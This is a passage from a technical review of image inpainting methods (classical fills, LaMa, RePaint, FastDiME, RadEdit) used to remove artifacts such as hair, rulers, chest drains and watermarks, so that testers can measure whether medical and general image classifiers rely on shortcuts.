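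Wighton and colleagues chose a method that continues edges but adds no texture. They argue that methods that add texture give more pleasing pictures but make larger assumptions about the hidden skin, which could bias later analysis. This concern is reasonable for removal tests too, although a smooth fill isn't neutral either, since real skin has noise and texture.

### Benchmarks with artificial hair

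Nobody knows what the skin under a real hair looked like, so most benchmarks add hair to a clean image and measure how well each method restores the original. The added hair varies in realism. Wighton and colleagues drew straight black lines. *Realistic Hair Simulation Using Image Blending* (2019) calls solid black hair unrealistic and instead blends hair from real images into the lesion. Simon Fraser University's *HairSim* generates hairs of varying thickness and supplies the exact mask.

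DullRazor's error per pixel was on average about a third higher than the isophote method's on one image of a benign mole with 1 to 196 hairs. The difference was largest at the heaviest cover, 58 percent of the image. Both methods did much worse on real hair, and Wighton and colleagues blame this mainly on the masks.

In *Skin Hair dataset*, Jaworek-Korjakowska, Wojcicka and colleagues cut hairs out of real images and pasted them onto 77 clean ones, making 252 pictures with dark, brown and light hair. They compared two classical fills with two learned ones. Of the learned fills, Hair SinGAN trains only on the visible parts of the picture it is repairing, while R-MNet trained on 170 of the 252 pictures.

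| Fill | MSE (lower is better) | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 7.4 | 40.3 dB | 0.959 |
| Telea | 7.1 | 40.6 dB | 0.959 |
| Hair SinGAN | 53.7 | 34.5 dB | 0.881 |
| R-MNet | 23.7 | 40.7 dB | 0.960 |

MSE is the mean squared difference in brightness. PSNR expresses the same error on a logarithmic scale as 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE). SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical images.

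R-MNet has the best PSNR but more than three times Telea's MSE. This can happen if it does slightly better on most pictures and much worse on a few, because large errors affect average MSE much more than average PSNR, which is logarithmic. The 252 pictures came from only 77 clean photographs, so unless the split kept all versions of a photograph together, R-MNet could have trained on some of the skin it later had to restore, which would have given it an advantage.

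Telea and Navier–Stokes score almost the same, as they do elsewhere. *Image Inpainting via Stochastic Dynamics* (2026) tests both on photographs of bottles and capsules. The two methods differ by 0.2 dB or less, while scores vary by 6 to 7 dB from one image to the next.

In *An Encoder-Decoder CNN for Hair Removal in Dermoscopic Images*, Talavera-Martínez, Bibiloni and González-Hidalgo (2020) trained a network on simulated hair and compared it with six traditional algorithms. According to Ashour and colleagues, the network outperformed the traditional algorithms, with a PSNR of 35.1 dB. Ashour and colleagues report PSNRs of 63 and 67 dB for their own harmonic method on simulated hair, but these are hard to reconcile with their MSEs of 26 and 33, which correspond to only about 34 and 33 dB.

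Abbas, Celebi and Fondón García (2011), in *Hair removal methods*, used 100 images with real hair and measured how much each method disturbed the lesion's texture. The disturbance was 23.1 percent for DullRazor, 15.2 for a fill based on differential equations, 10.5 for patch copying and 4.5 for their own method. Their method is also called fast marching, but it uses a later fill by Bornemann and März that follows the direction of local structure. The comparison favours their method because each fill came with a different hair detector, of which theirs was the most accurate, and because the texture measure relied on reference images repaired with their fill.

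None of these scores measures how a classifier responds. For example, two fills of a 1,000-pixel mask could both have an MSE of 25 under the mask, one because it is wrong by 5 brightness levels everywhere, and the other because ten adjacent pixels are 50 levels too dark and the rest are perfect. Only the second fill puts a dark dot on the skin, which a melanoma classifier might treat as pigment.

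Which fill ranks higher can depend on the score used. *From Redaction to Restoration* (2026) filled text boxes in medical images and found an SSIM of 0.96 for Telea and 0.83 for diffusion models, although Telea's pixel error was slightly higher. The paper notes that diffusion models can add fine detail that looks good but lowers SSIM. Hair SinGAN has the worst scores in the table above, yet Jaworek-Korjakowska and colleagues judged its fills the hardest to spot by eye.

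LPIPS is closer to what a tester needs because it compares two images by the internal activations they produce in a trained neural network. *A Well-Posed Fourth-Order Navier-Stokes Model for Image Inpainting* (2026) reports it for 100 everyday photographs with large blocks missing. Telea's PSNR was only 0.6 dB below that of LaMa, a learned inpainter, but its LPIPS distance from the true image was 2.6 times as large. However, the classifier under test may respond to different features than the network LPIPS uses.

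### Six ways to clean fetal ultrasound images

Mikolaj and colleagues compared fills by their effect on classification. The task was to recognise which standard view of a fetus an ultrasound image showed (head, abdomen, femur or other), and text and calipers on the images gave clues to the answer. They covered these marks with black boxes or noise, or filled them by bilinear interpolation or Telea's fast marching. They also tried two learned methods, a U-Net that redraws the image without the marks and a generative adversarial network (GAN) designed to remove text from photographs.

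For each method, they trained a new classifier on cleaned images. The 2,830 training images all originally carried text and calipers. They tested on 423 images with such marks and 391 without, both from the same national database, and on 9,056 unmarked images from another country. They repeated the training ten times with resampled data. The table gives mean accuracy, with p values for the difference from a classifier trained on the raw images.

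| Training images | Marked test images | Unmarked, same database | Unmarked, other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 97.0% | 85.6% | 80.5% |
| Black box | 96.3% (p = 0.17) | 91.7% (p = 0.0003) | 79.2% (p = 0.38) |
| Noise | 95.8% (p = 0.07) | 92.9% (p = 0.00003) | 80.6% (p = 0.97) |
| Bilinear interpolation | 96.1% (p = 0.16) | 93.7% (p = 0.00001) | 80.3% (p = 0.91) |
| Fast marching | 96.7% (p = 0.67) | 93.8% (p = 0.00001) | 80.8% (p = 0.82) |
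| GAN | 95.9% (p = 0.10) | 92.7% (p = 0.00004) | 80.4% (p = 0.96) |
| U-Net | 96.5% (p = 0.40) | 93.8% (p = 0.000007) | 79.4% (p = 0.49) |

The classifier trained on raw images lost 11 points when the marks were absent, and every cleaning method recovered more than half of that loss. Some of the remaining gap may come from image quality, since sonographers put calipers on their best images. Interpolation and fast marching did as well as the U-Net and about a point better than the GAN, but results varied too much between runs for that difference to rank the methods.

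Mikolaj and colleagues suggest that the learned methods gained nothing because they redraw the whole image, whereas the simple ones change only the marked pixels. Another, simpler reason is that neither network was trained on the true pixels under a caliper. The U-Net's training targets were images filled by bilinear interpolation, and the GAN's training images came from the same source, so there was little reason to expect either network to beat interpolation.

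Cleaning did not help on the images from the other country. When Mikolaj and colleagues trained on a mixture in which 23 percent of the images originally had no marks, accuracy on the other country's images rose to 84.7 percent without cleaning. Cleaning the mixture lowered that accuracy to between 80.9 and 83.1 percent, and the drop was significant for the black box (p = 0.013) and the U-Net (p = 0.011).

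These results come from training on cleaned images, so they support removal tests only indirectly. A classifier trained on thousands of filled images can learn to ignore the fills. In a removal test, the classifier has usually been trained on raw images, without fills, so a fill that is harmless in training, such as a black rectangle, may still change its prediction.

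## Learned and diffusion-based fills

Learned inpainting models draw on thousands of training images as well as the one being repaired, so they can fill a wide hole with realistic texture and continue a lesion border across it. But they also learn what else tends to appear in such images, including rulers, hair and chest drains, which leads to errors that don't occur with classical methods.

### Filling the hole in one pass

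A feed-forward inpainter takes an image with a hole in it and its mask, and produces the filled image in one pass through a neural network. The designs differ mainly in how they use information from far outside the hole. GMCNN runs three branches with different filter sizes in parallel. LaMa uses Fourier convolutions, which let a single layer combine information from the whole image. The Mask-Aware Transformer (MAT) uses attention, which weights distant parts of the image by their relevance to the missing region.

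Developers train an inpainting network by covering randomly shaped regions of ordinary photographs and adjusting the network to reduce the difference between its fill and the hidden pixels. The photographs need no labels because the hidden pixels are the correct answer.

Ollamberganov, Utemuratov and colleagues, in *Hair removal in dermoscopic images using SegFormer and inpainting*, combined MAT and LaMa to fill hair. Their training loss has four terms:

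L = λ₁L_rec + λ₂L_perc + λ₃L_style + λ₄L_adv

L_rec sums the absolute pixel differences under the mask. Used alone, it tends to produce blur, because an intermediate value gives the lowest expected error where several textures are plausible. The other terms push the fill towards realistic detail. L_perc compares the activations that the two images produce in a pretrained network, and L_style compares the correlations between those activations, which capture texture. L_adv comes from a second network that learns to tell restored images from real ones.

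L_rec is also why the training images must be free of the artifact. If a training mask covers real hair, the hidden pixels are hair, and the network lowers its loss by painting hair. A random mask that covers only the middle of a hair is just as bad, because the network learns to join the two visible ends. In a removal test, it would then redraw any hair whose ends the mask missed.

Developers can avoid this by training only on hair-free images, or by pasting artificial hair onto them so that the true skin is known. There are enough such images. Ollamberganov and colleagues' own table lists 4,916 of 8,008 training images as free of hair. (They say that about 80 percent of the moles in the nevus class have hair, but that figure is the share of nevi among lightly hairy images. By their counts, about 43 percent of nevi have hair.)

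The hybrid reached a PSNR of 30.4 dB and an SSIM of 0.915, compared with 28.9 dB and 0.889 for LaMa alone and 24.1 dB and 0.811 for DullRazor. Each method used its own hair detector, so better masks may explain part of the improvement. The hybrid sometimes smoothed the skin texture under dense, thick hair.

Feed-forward networks can also do badly on mask shapes they were not trained on. *RePaint* (Lugmayr et al., 2022) compares LaMa with its own diffusion method on 100 photographs of faces. With narrow brush strokes as masks, both methods had an LPIPS distance of 0.028 from the true image. When the mask removed every second row of pixels, LaMa's distance was 0.083 and RePaint's was 0.009. The paper attributes LaMa's result to overfitting to the training masks. A few scattered hairs look much like the brush strokes, but a dense covering of parallel hairs is closer to the mask of alternating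 rows.

### How a diffusion model fills a hole

A diffusion model learns to generate images by removing noise. In training, developers add random noise ε to a clean image x₀:

x_t = √ā_t · x₀ + √(1 − ā_t) · ε

The number ā_t falls from 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases, so noise gradually replaces the image. The network predicts the noise ε from x_t and t.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.40 on a scale from −1 to 1, ā_t is 0.64 and the noise is 0.50. The noisy pixel is then 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.62. If the network predicts the noise correctly, rearranging the formula gives (0.62 − 0.6 × 0.50) / 0.8 = 0.40, the original brightness. If it predicts a noise of 0.40 instead, the estimated brightness is 0.475.

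To generate an image, a diffusion model starts from pure noise. Over many steps, it predicts the noise in the image and removes a little of it, usually adding a small amount of fresh noise each time.

That produces a whole new picture. RePaint turns the same model into an inpainter without retraining it. Let k be 1 for pixels to keep and 0 for pixels in the hole. Each step from t to t − 1 then has four parts:

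1. Take the original image and add the amount of noise that belongs to level t − 1. This gives x_known = √ā_{t−1} · x₀ + √(1 − ā_{t−1}) · ε.
2. Denoise the current picture by one step to get x_new.
3. Combine them as x_{t−1} = k ⊙ x_known + (1 − k) ⊙ x_new, where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel.
4. Add noise to return to level t, and repeat parts 1 to 3 several times before moving on.

Part 3 re-imposes the known pixels, so the network always denoises the hole in the context of its real surroundings. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026), which uses RePaint to fill dead regions of a particle detector, points out that the last step returns the known values exactly because the noise has shrunk to zero by then.

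Part 4 is needed because part 1 adds noise to the known pixels without accounting for what the model has generated in the hole. The two regions then fit together poorly, and later steps make progressively smaller changes, so they cannot fully repair the mismatch. Repeating each step lets the two regions adjust to each other. Without part 4, Lugmayr and colleagues' model filled a hole in a picture of a dog with fur that matched the coat but made no anatomical sense. On 32 everyday photographs, running every step four times lowered the LPIPS distance from 0.168 to 0.134. Using the same computation for 1,000 smaller steps lowered it only to 0.161.

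The benefit levels off at about ten repetitions, the number Lugmayr and colleagues used with 250 noise levels. Repeating steps makes RePaint much slower than a feed-forward network, but it accepts a mask of any shape because it was trained without masks.

### Latent diffusion and pasting the original back

Latent diffusion saves computation by working on a compressed image. An encoder E turns the image x into a small grid of numbers z = E(x), the diffusion model edits z, and a decoder D turns the result back into an image. Mangussi, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting*, reviewed 60 studies and found that a third used latent diffusion, including only 2 of the 18 studies on artifact removal.

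The compression causes two problems for removal tests. The first is that the autoencoder does not reproduce the image exactly, so D(E(x)) differs slightly from x even where the diffusion model changes nothing.

The grid is also coarse. A typical encoder reduces a 512 × 512 image to 64 × 64 cells, each representing a block of 8 × 8 pixels. A hair three pixels wide covers less than half the width of a block, but the model has to replace the whole cell. The encoder computes each cell partly from pixels outside its block, so cells just beyond the mask can still carry some information about the hair.

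Pasting the original pixels back outside the mask deals with the first problem:

x′ = k ⊙ x + (1 − k) ⊙ D(z)

Pasting the original pixels back outside the mask makes x and x′ identical there, so the prediction gap can come only from pixels under the mask. There is little reason to skip this step in an ordinary removal test, but it can create a seam. If the decoder makes the skin three brightness levels lighter everywhere, the pasted image has a three-level jump along the edge of the mask. Blending the two images over a few pixels softens the jump but again changes some pixels outside the mask. Pasting also brings back any shadow of the ruler that lay outside the mask.

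Published quality scores rarely help a tester decide whether to paste the original pixels back outside the filled area. Mangussi and colleagues, for example, did this for all ten models they compared before computing PSNR and SSIM. That is a fair way to judge the fill, but the scores don't show how much a model distorts the rest of the picture.

### FastDiME: removing an artifact without drawing a mask

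FastDiME, the method Weng and colleagues used to remove rulers, needs a classifier that recognises the artifact, separate from the melanoma classifier under test. The tester trains this ruler classifier on images labelled as having a ruler or not, and doesn't need to supply a mask.

FastDiME first adds noise to the original picture, but only up to an intermediate level (step 160 of 400 for medical images), so that the broad layout survives. It then denoises the picture step by step. At each step it works out how small changes in the pixels would affect a loss, and shifts the result in the direction that lowers it:

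μ_guided = μ − Σ · ∇(λ_c L_c + λ₁ L₁)

Here μ is the denoised image the model would produce without guidance, and Σ is the variance of the step. L_c is small when the ruler classifier detects no ruler, and L₁ is the pixel difference from the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

A classifier trained on clean photographs gives unreliable gradients on noisy ones. An earlier method, DiME, solved this by running all the remaining denoising steps every time it needed a gradient. Starting from step 60, that takes about 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 denoising passes instead of 60. FastDiME uses the one-pass estimate from the numerical example above:

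x̄_t = (x_t − √(1 − ā_t) · ε̂) / √ā_t

where ε̂ is the predicted noise. This estimate is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one, so it is blurry in the early steps. Weng and colleagues argue that blur matters little for artifacts, which are often confined to one part of the picture. For 1,000 small pictures of faces, DiME took 12 hours and 10 minutes. FastDiME took 36 minutes without its masking step and 46 minutes with it, a 20-fold and a 16-fold gain.

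Masking begins halfway through, when the estimate is sharp enough. FastDiME marks the pixels where x̄_t differs from the original by more than a threshold, dilates the marked area with a 21-pixel square, and replaces everything outside it with a noisy copy of the original, much as RePaint does. It recomputes the mask at every step. Because the mask covers whatever the model has changed, it can include a ruler's shadow that a colour threshold would miss, but it can also include part of the lesion if the model has changed the lesion too.

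Weng and colleagues tested image quality on pictures that all contained the artifact. The table gives the results for DiME, then FastDiME. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the statistics of two sets of images as measured by a pretrained network, and lower is better. The last column is the mean absolute change in the artifact classifier's output. A large change suggests that the artifact is gone.

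| Artifact | Test images | Pixel difference from original | FID | Change in artifact classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers (skin) | 173 | 0.078 → 0.063 | 121.5 → 86.0 | 0.52 → 0.37 |
| Pacemakers (chest X-ray) | 202 | 0.111 → 0.090 | 73.3 → 61.4 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| Chest drains (chest X-ray) | 164 | 0.075 → 0.055 | 94.3 → 64.1 | 0.25 → 0.22 |

FastDiME's images are closer to the originals and more realistic on all three sets, but its removals changed the artifact classifier's output less, especially for rulers. Some of the gain in quality may come from editing less, since an unedited copy would have a perfect score in both quality columns. When Weng and colleagues doubled the masking threshold on the pacemaker images, which shrinks the editable area, the pixel difference fell from 0.090 to 0.036 and FID from 61 to 39. The FID values are also rough, since Lugmayr and colleagues note that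 a reliable FID for inpainting usually takes more than 1,000 images.

For a removal test, the last column matters most. An average change of 0.22 for chest drains suggests that many drains were still partly visible, or that the classifier's confidence in them was low to begin with. A large change doesn't prove removal either, because the same classifier guided the edit. Small pixel changes can flip a classifier's output without erasing the object, and once the output flips, the guidance stops. Weng and colleagues attribute most of their failures to this.

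### RadEdit: separate masks for what to change and what to keep

Doctors treat a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a chest drain. The two therefore appear together in X-rays, and a generator trained on these images learns to associate them. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained a latent diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays with text descriptions. When they used LANCE, an existing editing method that doesn't use masks, to erase a pneumothorax from an image, the drain disappeared too.

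They also tried DiffEdit, which predicts a mask by comparing the model's outputs for two text prompts. Its masks often left out parts of the pneumothorax and included the drain. Their Dice score, an overlap measure with a maximum of 100, was only 18.4. Tuning the settings separately for each image, which requires knowing the correct mask, raised it only to 33.8.

RadEdit takes two masks from the user, an edit mask for the region that must change and a keep mask for the region that must not. It works as follows:

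1. Add noise to the original at every level, and record the noise that would lead the model back to the original.
2. Start from the noisiest version and predict the noise twice at each step, once with a text prompt and once without.
3. Inside the edit mask, exaggerate the difference between the two predictions: ε = ε_plain + 15 (ε_prompt − ε_plain). If the plain prediction is 0.50 and the prompted one 0.52, the model uses 0.80.
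4. Outside the edit mask, use the plain prediction.
5. Inside the keep mask, put back the recorded version of the original.

RadEdit uses two masks and lets pixels outside both change slightly so that the edit blends in. DiffEdit freezes everything outside its single mask. When Pérez-García and colleagues used DiffEdit to add a white patch of diseased lung next to the heart, it left a dark gap along the mask's edge.

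If a pixel lies in both masks, the keep mask takes precedence because step 5 comes last. Pérez-García and colleagues assume that the correlated features mostly don't overlap. This assumption fails when a drain runs through the trapped air, and a thin strip of pneumothorax remains around the drain.

RadEdit reverses the usual removal test by erasing the pneumothorax and keeping the chest drain, rather than erasing the drain and checking whether the pneumothorax prediction falls. A classifier that relies on the drain will still predict a pneumothorax. Real images with a drain but no pneumothorax are scarce. The test set had only 16, and RadEdit added about 630 edited ones. A second experiment produced 2,774 images by erasing the signs of COVID-19 and leaving the rest of each image unchanged, including the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, which differ between hospitals.

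In each experiment they compared a classifier trained on biased data with one that had less opportunity to use the shortcut:

| What RadEdit erased | Classifier | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Trained on images where drains nearly always mean pneumothorax | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax | Trained on other data, and also to outline pneumothoraxes and drains | 93.7% | 81.7% |
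| COVID-19 signs | Positive and negative images from different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 signs | Positive and negative images from the same source | 74.4% | 76.0% |

No edited image should show the disease, so accuracy on these images is the same as specificity. The first classifier still predicted a pneumothorax in 82 percent of them. The second classifier in each pair is a check on the editing, because it should also have failed if RadEdit had left the disease in place or badly damaged the images, and it mostly didn't.

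The similar figures of 74.4 and 76.0 percent measure different things, because the real test images include sick patients and the edited ones don't. The better pneumothorax classifier also lost 12 points. Pérez-García and colleagues attribute this to some remaining reliance on drains, but leftover pneumothorax could have the same effect. Residue tends to hide a shortcut in an ordinary removal test, but in the reversed test it exaggerates one, because a classifier that correctly detects the remaining disease appears to be relying on the drain. Leftover disease could still explain only a small part of the first classifier's 75-point drop, unless the second classifier misses traces of disease that the first one detects.

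To run the ordinary test, a tester can swap the masks so that the edit mask covers the drain and the keep mask covers the pneumothorax. In both versions, someone must outline the disease as well as the device, which takes more work than any of the other methods.

### Repainting the artifact

A generator fills a hole with whatever is likely given its training images. Rulers are common in the ISIC images, so a model trained on that collection can fill the hole with another ruler. This is much more likely if the mask misses a few graduation marks or the end of the ruler, because in the training images such marks nearly always belong to a ruler.

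Weng and colleagues' experiments with faces show how strongly the surrounding pixels can bias a fill toward the original content. They used guided diffusion to add or remove smiles and, by the classifier's output, this worked in 99.8 percent of pictures. When they then ran RePaint without guidance on the changed region to tidy up the result, the success rate fell to 64 percent. Smiles also affect the cheeks and eyes, which probably makes them harder to remove than a ruler, but hair that continues on both sides of a mask gives a similarly strong cue.

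Choosing the training images carefully can help keep an inpainting model from painting back what it is supposed to remove. To erase lesions from mammograms, Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, trained their diffusion model only on mammograms with no findings. They excluded even benign findings, in case the model learned to paint something like a lesion. They then used RePaint to fill the lesion areas.

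For rulers, the equivalent is to train only on images without rulers. Rulers appear more often with cancers than with benign moles, so this removes more cancers from the training set and could bias the fill towards benign-looking skin. The bias is probably small, because in the sample that Mikołajczyk and colleagues labelled, dropping the images with rulers would lower the share of cancers only from 50 to 47 percent. Dropping those with dark frames would lower it to 44 percent. Training on healthy skin alone would be worse, because where a ruler covers part of a lesion, the model would tend to fill that part with healthy skin.

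### Removing the disease along with the device

If a generator erases some of the pneumothorax along with the drain, the effect of removing signs of disease can be mistaken for reliance on the drain. The same problem occurs when a fill erases the edge of a melanoma along with a ruler. This error is harder to notice than a ruler that the generator has painted back in.

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) measured how often a chest X-ray generator makes unrequested changes, though they used it to add diseases rather than remove devices. Two readers examined 800 edited images. When the requested finding was fluid in the lungs, an enlarged heart also appeared in 92 percent of images, which is medically reasonable because heart failure often causes both. But it appeared in 35 to 50 percent of images for every other requested finding, including hernias and lung masses. The readers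 saw no unedited images for comparison, so some of these judgments may be false alarms. Cooke and colleagues also warn that the generator may make changes too subtle for readers to see.

Guiding the generator with a classifier can make the edits worse if the classifier has learned the same association. *PRISM* (Kumar, Kriz and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier-guided generator that was meant to remove the disease from an X-ray showing fluid around the lung. The generator left the diseased area unchanged, but the classifier still scored the result as healthy because it associated the disease with a medical device. Another guided generator failed to remove the devices themselves.

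PRISM does not use a guiding classifier. It fine-tunes Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, on chest X-rays and removes devices by changing the text prompt from a patient "with lots of medical devices" to one without them. Kumar and colleagues present examples in which the devices disappear and the disease remains. However, PRISM has no mask, and its training images come from a collection in which devices and disease tend to occur together, so nothing in the method prevents it from removing the disease along with the devices.

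Weng and colleagues guide the diffusion model with a classifier, but for the medical images they trained that classifier only on patients with the disease. Within that group, having a pacemaker can't be correlated with having the disease, so the classifier's gradient is less likely to alter signs of the disease. This precaution is easy to take and combines well with a mask. It can't correct associations that the diffusion model learned from training on both sick and healthy patients.

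### Inventing structure

The larger the hole, the less the surroundings determine its contents. Lugmayr and colleagues tested an extreme case, keeping only the central 64 × 64 pixels of a 256 × 256 picture. On faces, RePaint's fills were farther from the true picture than LaMa's (LPIPS distance of 0.435 versus 0.342), yet people found RePaint's more realistic about three times out of four. A tester who picks the most realistic fill may therefore pick a less accurate one. Removing a wide dark frame from a skin image is a milder version of the same problem, since the model has to invent skin where the camera recorded none. In Garcia and colleagues' study, radiologists gave lower ratings to larger fills.

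A generator can also add false structure when the test image differs from its training images, because it makes the picture more like the ones it was trained on. Pérez-García and colleagues edited X-rays from a collection outside the generator's training data. Without masks, one edit turned the drain into something like a wire and added parts of a face, arms and abdomen that were not in the original. Subtler changes also occur. They added fluid to healthy lungs without masks and ran a lung-outlining network on the results. Its Dice score against the original outlines was 80.1, compared with 93.9 when they used RadEdit's masks and 95.5 on unedited images. Much of the drop without masks presumably comes from lung borders that moved.

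Sometimes a generator fails to paint what it was trained to paint. *PCaPaint* (2026) examines this problem in models that add tumours to healthy scans. Such a model receives a noisy image and a clean copy with the tumour area blanked out. Outside the blank area, it can calculate the noise by subtracting one image from the other. If the tumour is small, this subtraction is nearly right for the image as a whole, so the model can reach a low training loss without learning to paint tumours. In use, it reproduces the healthy tissue instead. *PCaPaint* reduces the problem by filling the blank area with random noise, which makes the subtraction much less accurate there. Hair and calipers also cover only a small part of an image, so an inpainter trained to remove them from the same kind of input could fail in a similar way.

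### Different fills from different random seeds

Most feed-forward inpainters always return the same fill for a given image and mask. A diffusion model starts from random noise and usually adds more at each step, so each random seed gives a different fill, and the classifier's output may change with the fill.

Suppose a classifier gives a lesion with a ruler a melanoma probability of 0.60, and five fills of the same mask give 0.30, 0.55, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.60. The prediction gaps are 0.30, 0.05, 0.10, 0.35 and 0, with a mean of 0.16. With a decision threshold of 0.50, the first and fourth fills flip the diagnosis and the others don't. A tester who made only one fill could report anything from no reliance to a gap of 0.35.

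Averaging over several seeds reduces this random error, and the spread across seeds shows how much of a single gap could be due to chance. Because the MAD counts jitter as an effect, one should average the signed gaps for each image before taking the absolute value. Mangussi and colleagues found that the medical inpainting literature has largely left this variation unexplored, although diffusion models make it easy to generate several fills. The extra computation is probably one reason, since RePaint is already slow and five fills take five times as long as one.

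Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the fills share. If every seed produces slightly paler skin than the real skin under the ruler, the mean gap includes the effect of the paler skin, however many fills the tester makes. A feed-forward inpainter has the same weakness, and because it produces the same fill every time, a biased fill can look more trustworthy than it is.

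## Prediction gaps measured by removing artifacts

Most of the main removal tests date from 2019 to 2024 and used networks that were already standard at the time, such as VGG16 and ResNet, so their exact figures may not hold for current classifiers. The tests are still useful for interpreting the size of a prediction gap.

### Watermarks

The best-known watermark shortcut is a copyright tag on horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 everyday photographs. About a fifth of its horse images carry the tag, usually at the bottom left. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, both trained on PASCAL VOC data. Fisher vectors are an older technique that summarises small patches of texture and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two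 classifiers had almost the same average precision on horses (81.6 percent for the network and 80.5 percent for the Fisher vector classifier), so one could not tell from these scores that they worked differently.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the copyright tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. Pasting the tag onto a sports car photograph made the Fisher vector classifier classify it as a horse. Both classifiers received the same edited images, so the network's steady output is some evidence that removing the tag had not damaged the image of the horse. But these are individual examples, not an average gap over all the tagged images. The network also recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edge of the picture, a shortcut that no test of the copyright tag could have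 revealed.

ImageNet, a much larger collection that many developers use to pretrain networks, has a similar problem in its carton class. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that some carton images have Chinese characters across the middle, and that a widely used VGG16 network relies on them to recognise cartons. The evidence came from clustering heatmaps of the pixels that contributed to each prediction. Erasing the characters would be a more direct test, but the fill would also replace part of the carton, making the result harder to interpret.

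In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added artifacts instead of removing them. They pasted seven random characters onto 998 ImageNet pictures and measured how well each class output of 20 pretrained networks separated the marked pictures from the unmarked ones. Chinese characters had a much stronger effect than Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits. They affected "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" as well as "carton", and in GoogLeNet as many as 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to them. Bykov and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that adding transparent Chinese watermarks lowered the performance of ImageNet networks by 10.6 percent on average.

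A removal test on real cartons would probably give a smaller gap than these insertions. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) point out that natural artifacts nearly always appear beside genuine evidence for the class, which weakens their influence. Suppose a classifier adds up its evidence and passes the total z through the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−z). The total starts at −1, a visible box adds 3, and the characters add another 3. A carton with characters has z = 5 and an output of 0.99. Erasing the characters lowers z to 2 and the output to 0.88, a gap of 0.11. Pasting the same characters onto a picture without a box raises z from −1 to 2 and the output from 0.27 to 0.88, a change of 0.61. The characters add 3 to z in both cases, but the box keeps the output high after they are erased.

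In *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, Hinns and Martens (2024) added watermarks to 10 percent of the horse images in a horse-versus-zebra training set and trained a classifier that reached about 95 percent accuracy. They then located watermarks using a segmentation model with the prompt "watermark" and inpainted them with Stable Diffusion 2. This flipped the predicted class for 24.5 percent of the detected watermarks.

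It is hard to tell how much of the 24.5 percent flip rate is due to the watermark. Hinns and Martens also blurred other objects, which flipped the prediction for 23.8 percent of banners, 21.7 percent of rocks and 21.2 percent of sandy areas. Rocks and sand may be genuine background cues for telling horses from zebras, and blurring a large area is a cruder edit than inpainting a small one. Still, without a comparable edit to a region that shouldn't affect the prediction, the flip rate doesn't show that the classifier relies on the watermark, though there was good reason to expect that it did. In a second experiment, with watermarks spread evenly over the four corners, 29.6 percent of the flips came from the bottom left, 25.9 percent from the top left and 22.2 percent from each of the right-hand corners. Hinns and Martens see a slight skew to the left, but 27 flips split 8, 7, 6 and 6 would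 give exactly these percentages, so the skew could easily be chance.

When a watermark is planted, the unmarked original still exists, so no inpainting is needed. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) tested horse-versus-zebra classifiers on watermarked and clean test images, with the watermark added to zebras. When the watermarking rate in training was 25 percent, accuracy differed by only 3.6 points between the two test sets. At higher rates the difference grew to 50 points, because the classifier called every marked image a zebra and every unmarked one a horse. Half the test images were zebras, so 3.6 points corresponds to a net change in predictions for about 7 percent of the zebras. That is far below the 24.5 percent that Hinns and Martens found, even though their watermarks were rarer in training. The classifiers and watermarks also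 differed, but inpainting errors may explain some of the gap.

### Coloured patches: removal, insertion and retraining

The coloured-patch study by Nauta and colleagues is still one of the clearest removal tests on medical images. In their data, only benign images had patches. They trained only the final layers of a VGG16 network, pretrained on everyday photographs, to recognise skin cancer. They filled the patches using GMCNN, an inpainting network pretrained on celebrity faces, which they trained further on patch-free skin images so that it would learn to paint only skin.

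They then used the same inpainter to remove the patches from the training images, trained a second classifier on the result, and tested both classifiers. They also pasted patches onto 361 malignant images, leaving out any where the patch would have covered part of the lesion.

| Test | Measure | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches removed from benign images | MAD | 0.268 | 0.044 |
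| | Predictions flipped | 21.1% | 0.6% |
| | Specificity, before → after | 99.9% → 78.8% | 99.9% → 99.3% |
| Patches added to malignant images | MAD | 0.462 | 0.206 |
| | Predictions flipped | 69.5% | 33.5% |
| | Sensitivity, before → after | 88.6% → 19.1% | 83.9% → 51.2% |

For the original classifier, removing the patch raised the predicted probability of cancer in 99.7 percent of the benign images. If the editing had only caused random disturbance, the probability would have fallen in about half of them. The classifier therefore relied on the patches, although it still classified most images correctly without them.

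The removal result may understate how much the patches matter, because the images that had them were probably easy to classify. Nauta and colleagues suspect that the classifier would have relied on the patches more if they had appeared beside harder lesions. The insertion test supports this, since adding a patch flipped more than three times as many predictions as removing one. Inserting a patch is also closer to the dangerous case, in which a doctor photographs a melanoma next to a calibration sticker.

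The results for the retrained classifier are harder to reconcile. Removing patches barely affected it, yet adding them still changed its prediction for a third of the malignant images. To check whether the added patches had covered something important, Nauta and colleagues inpainted the same areas instead, which had no comparable effect. They suggest that the retrained classifier responded unpredictably to patches because it had never seen one.

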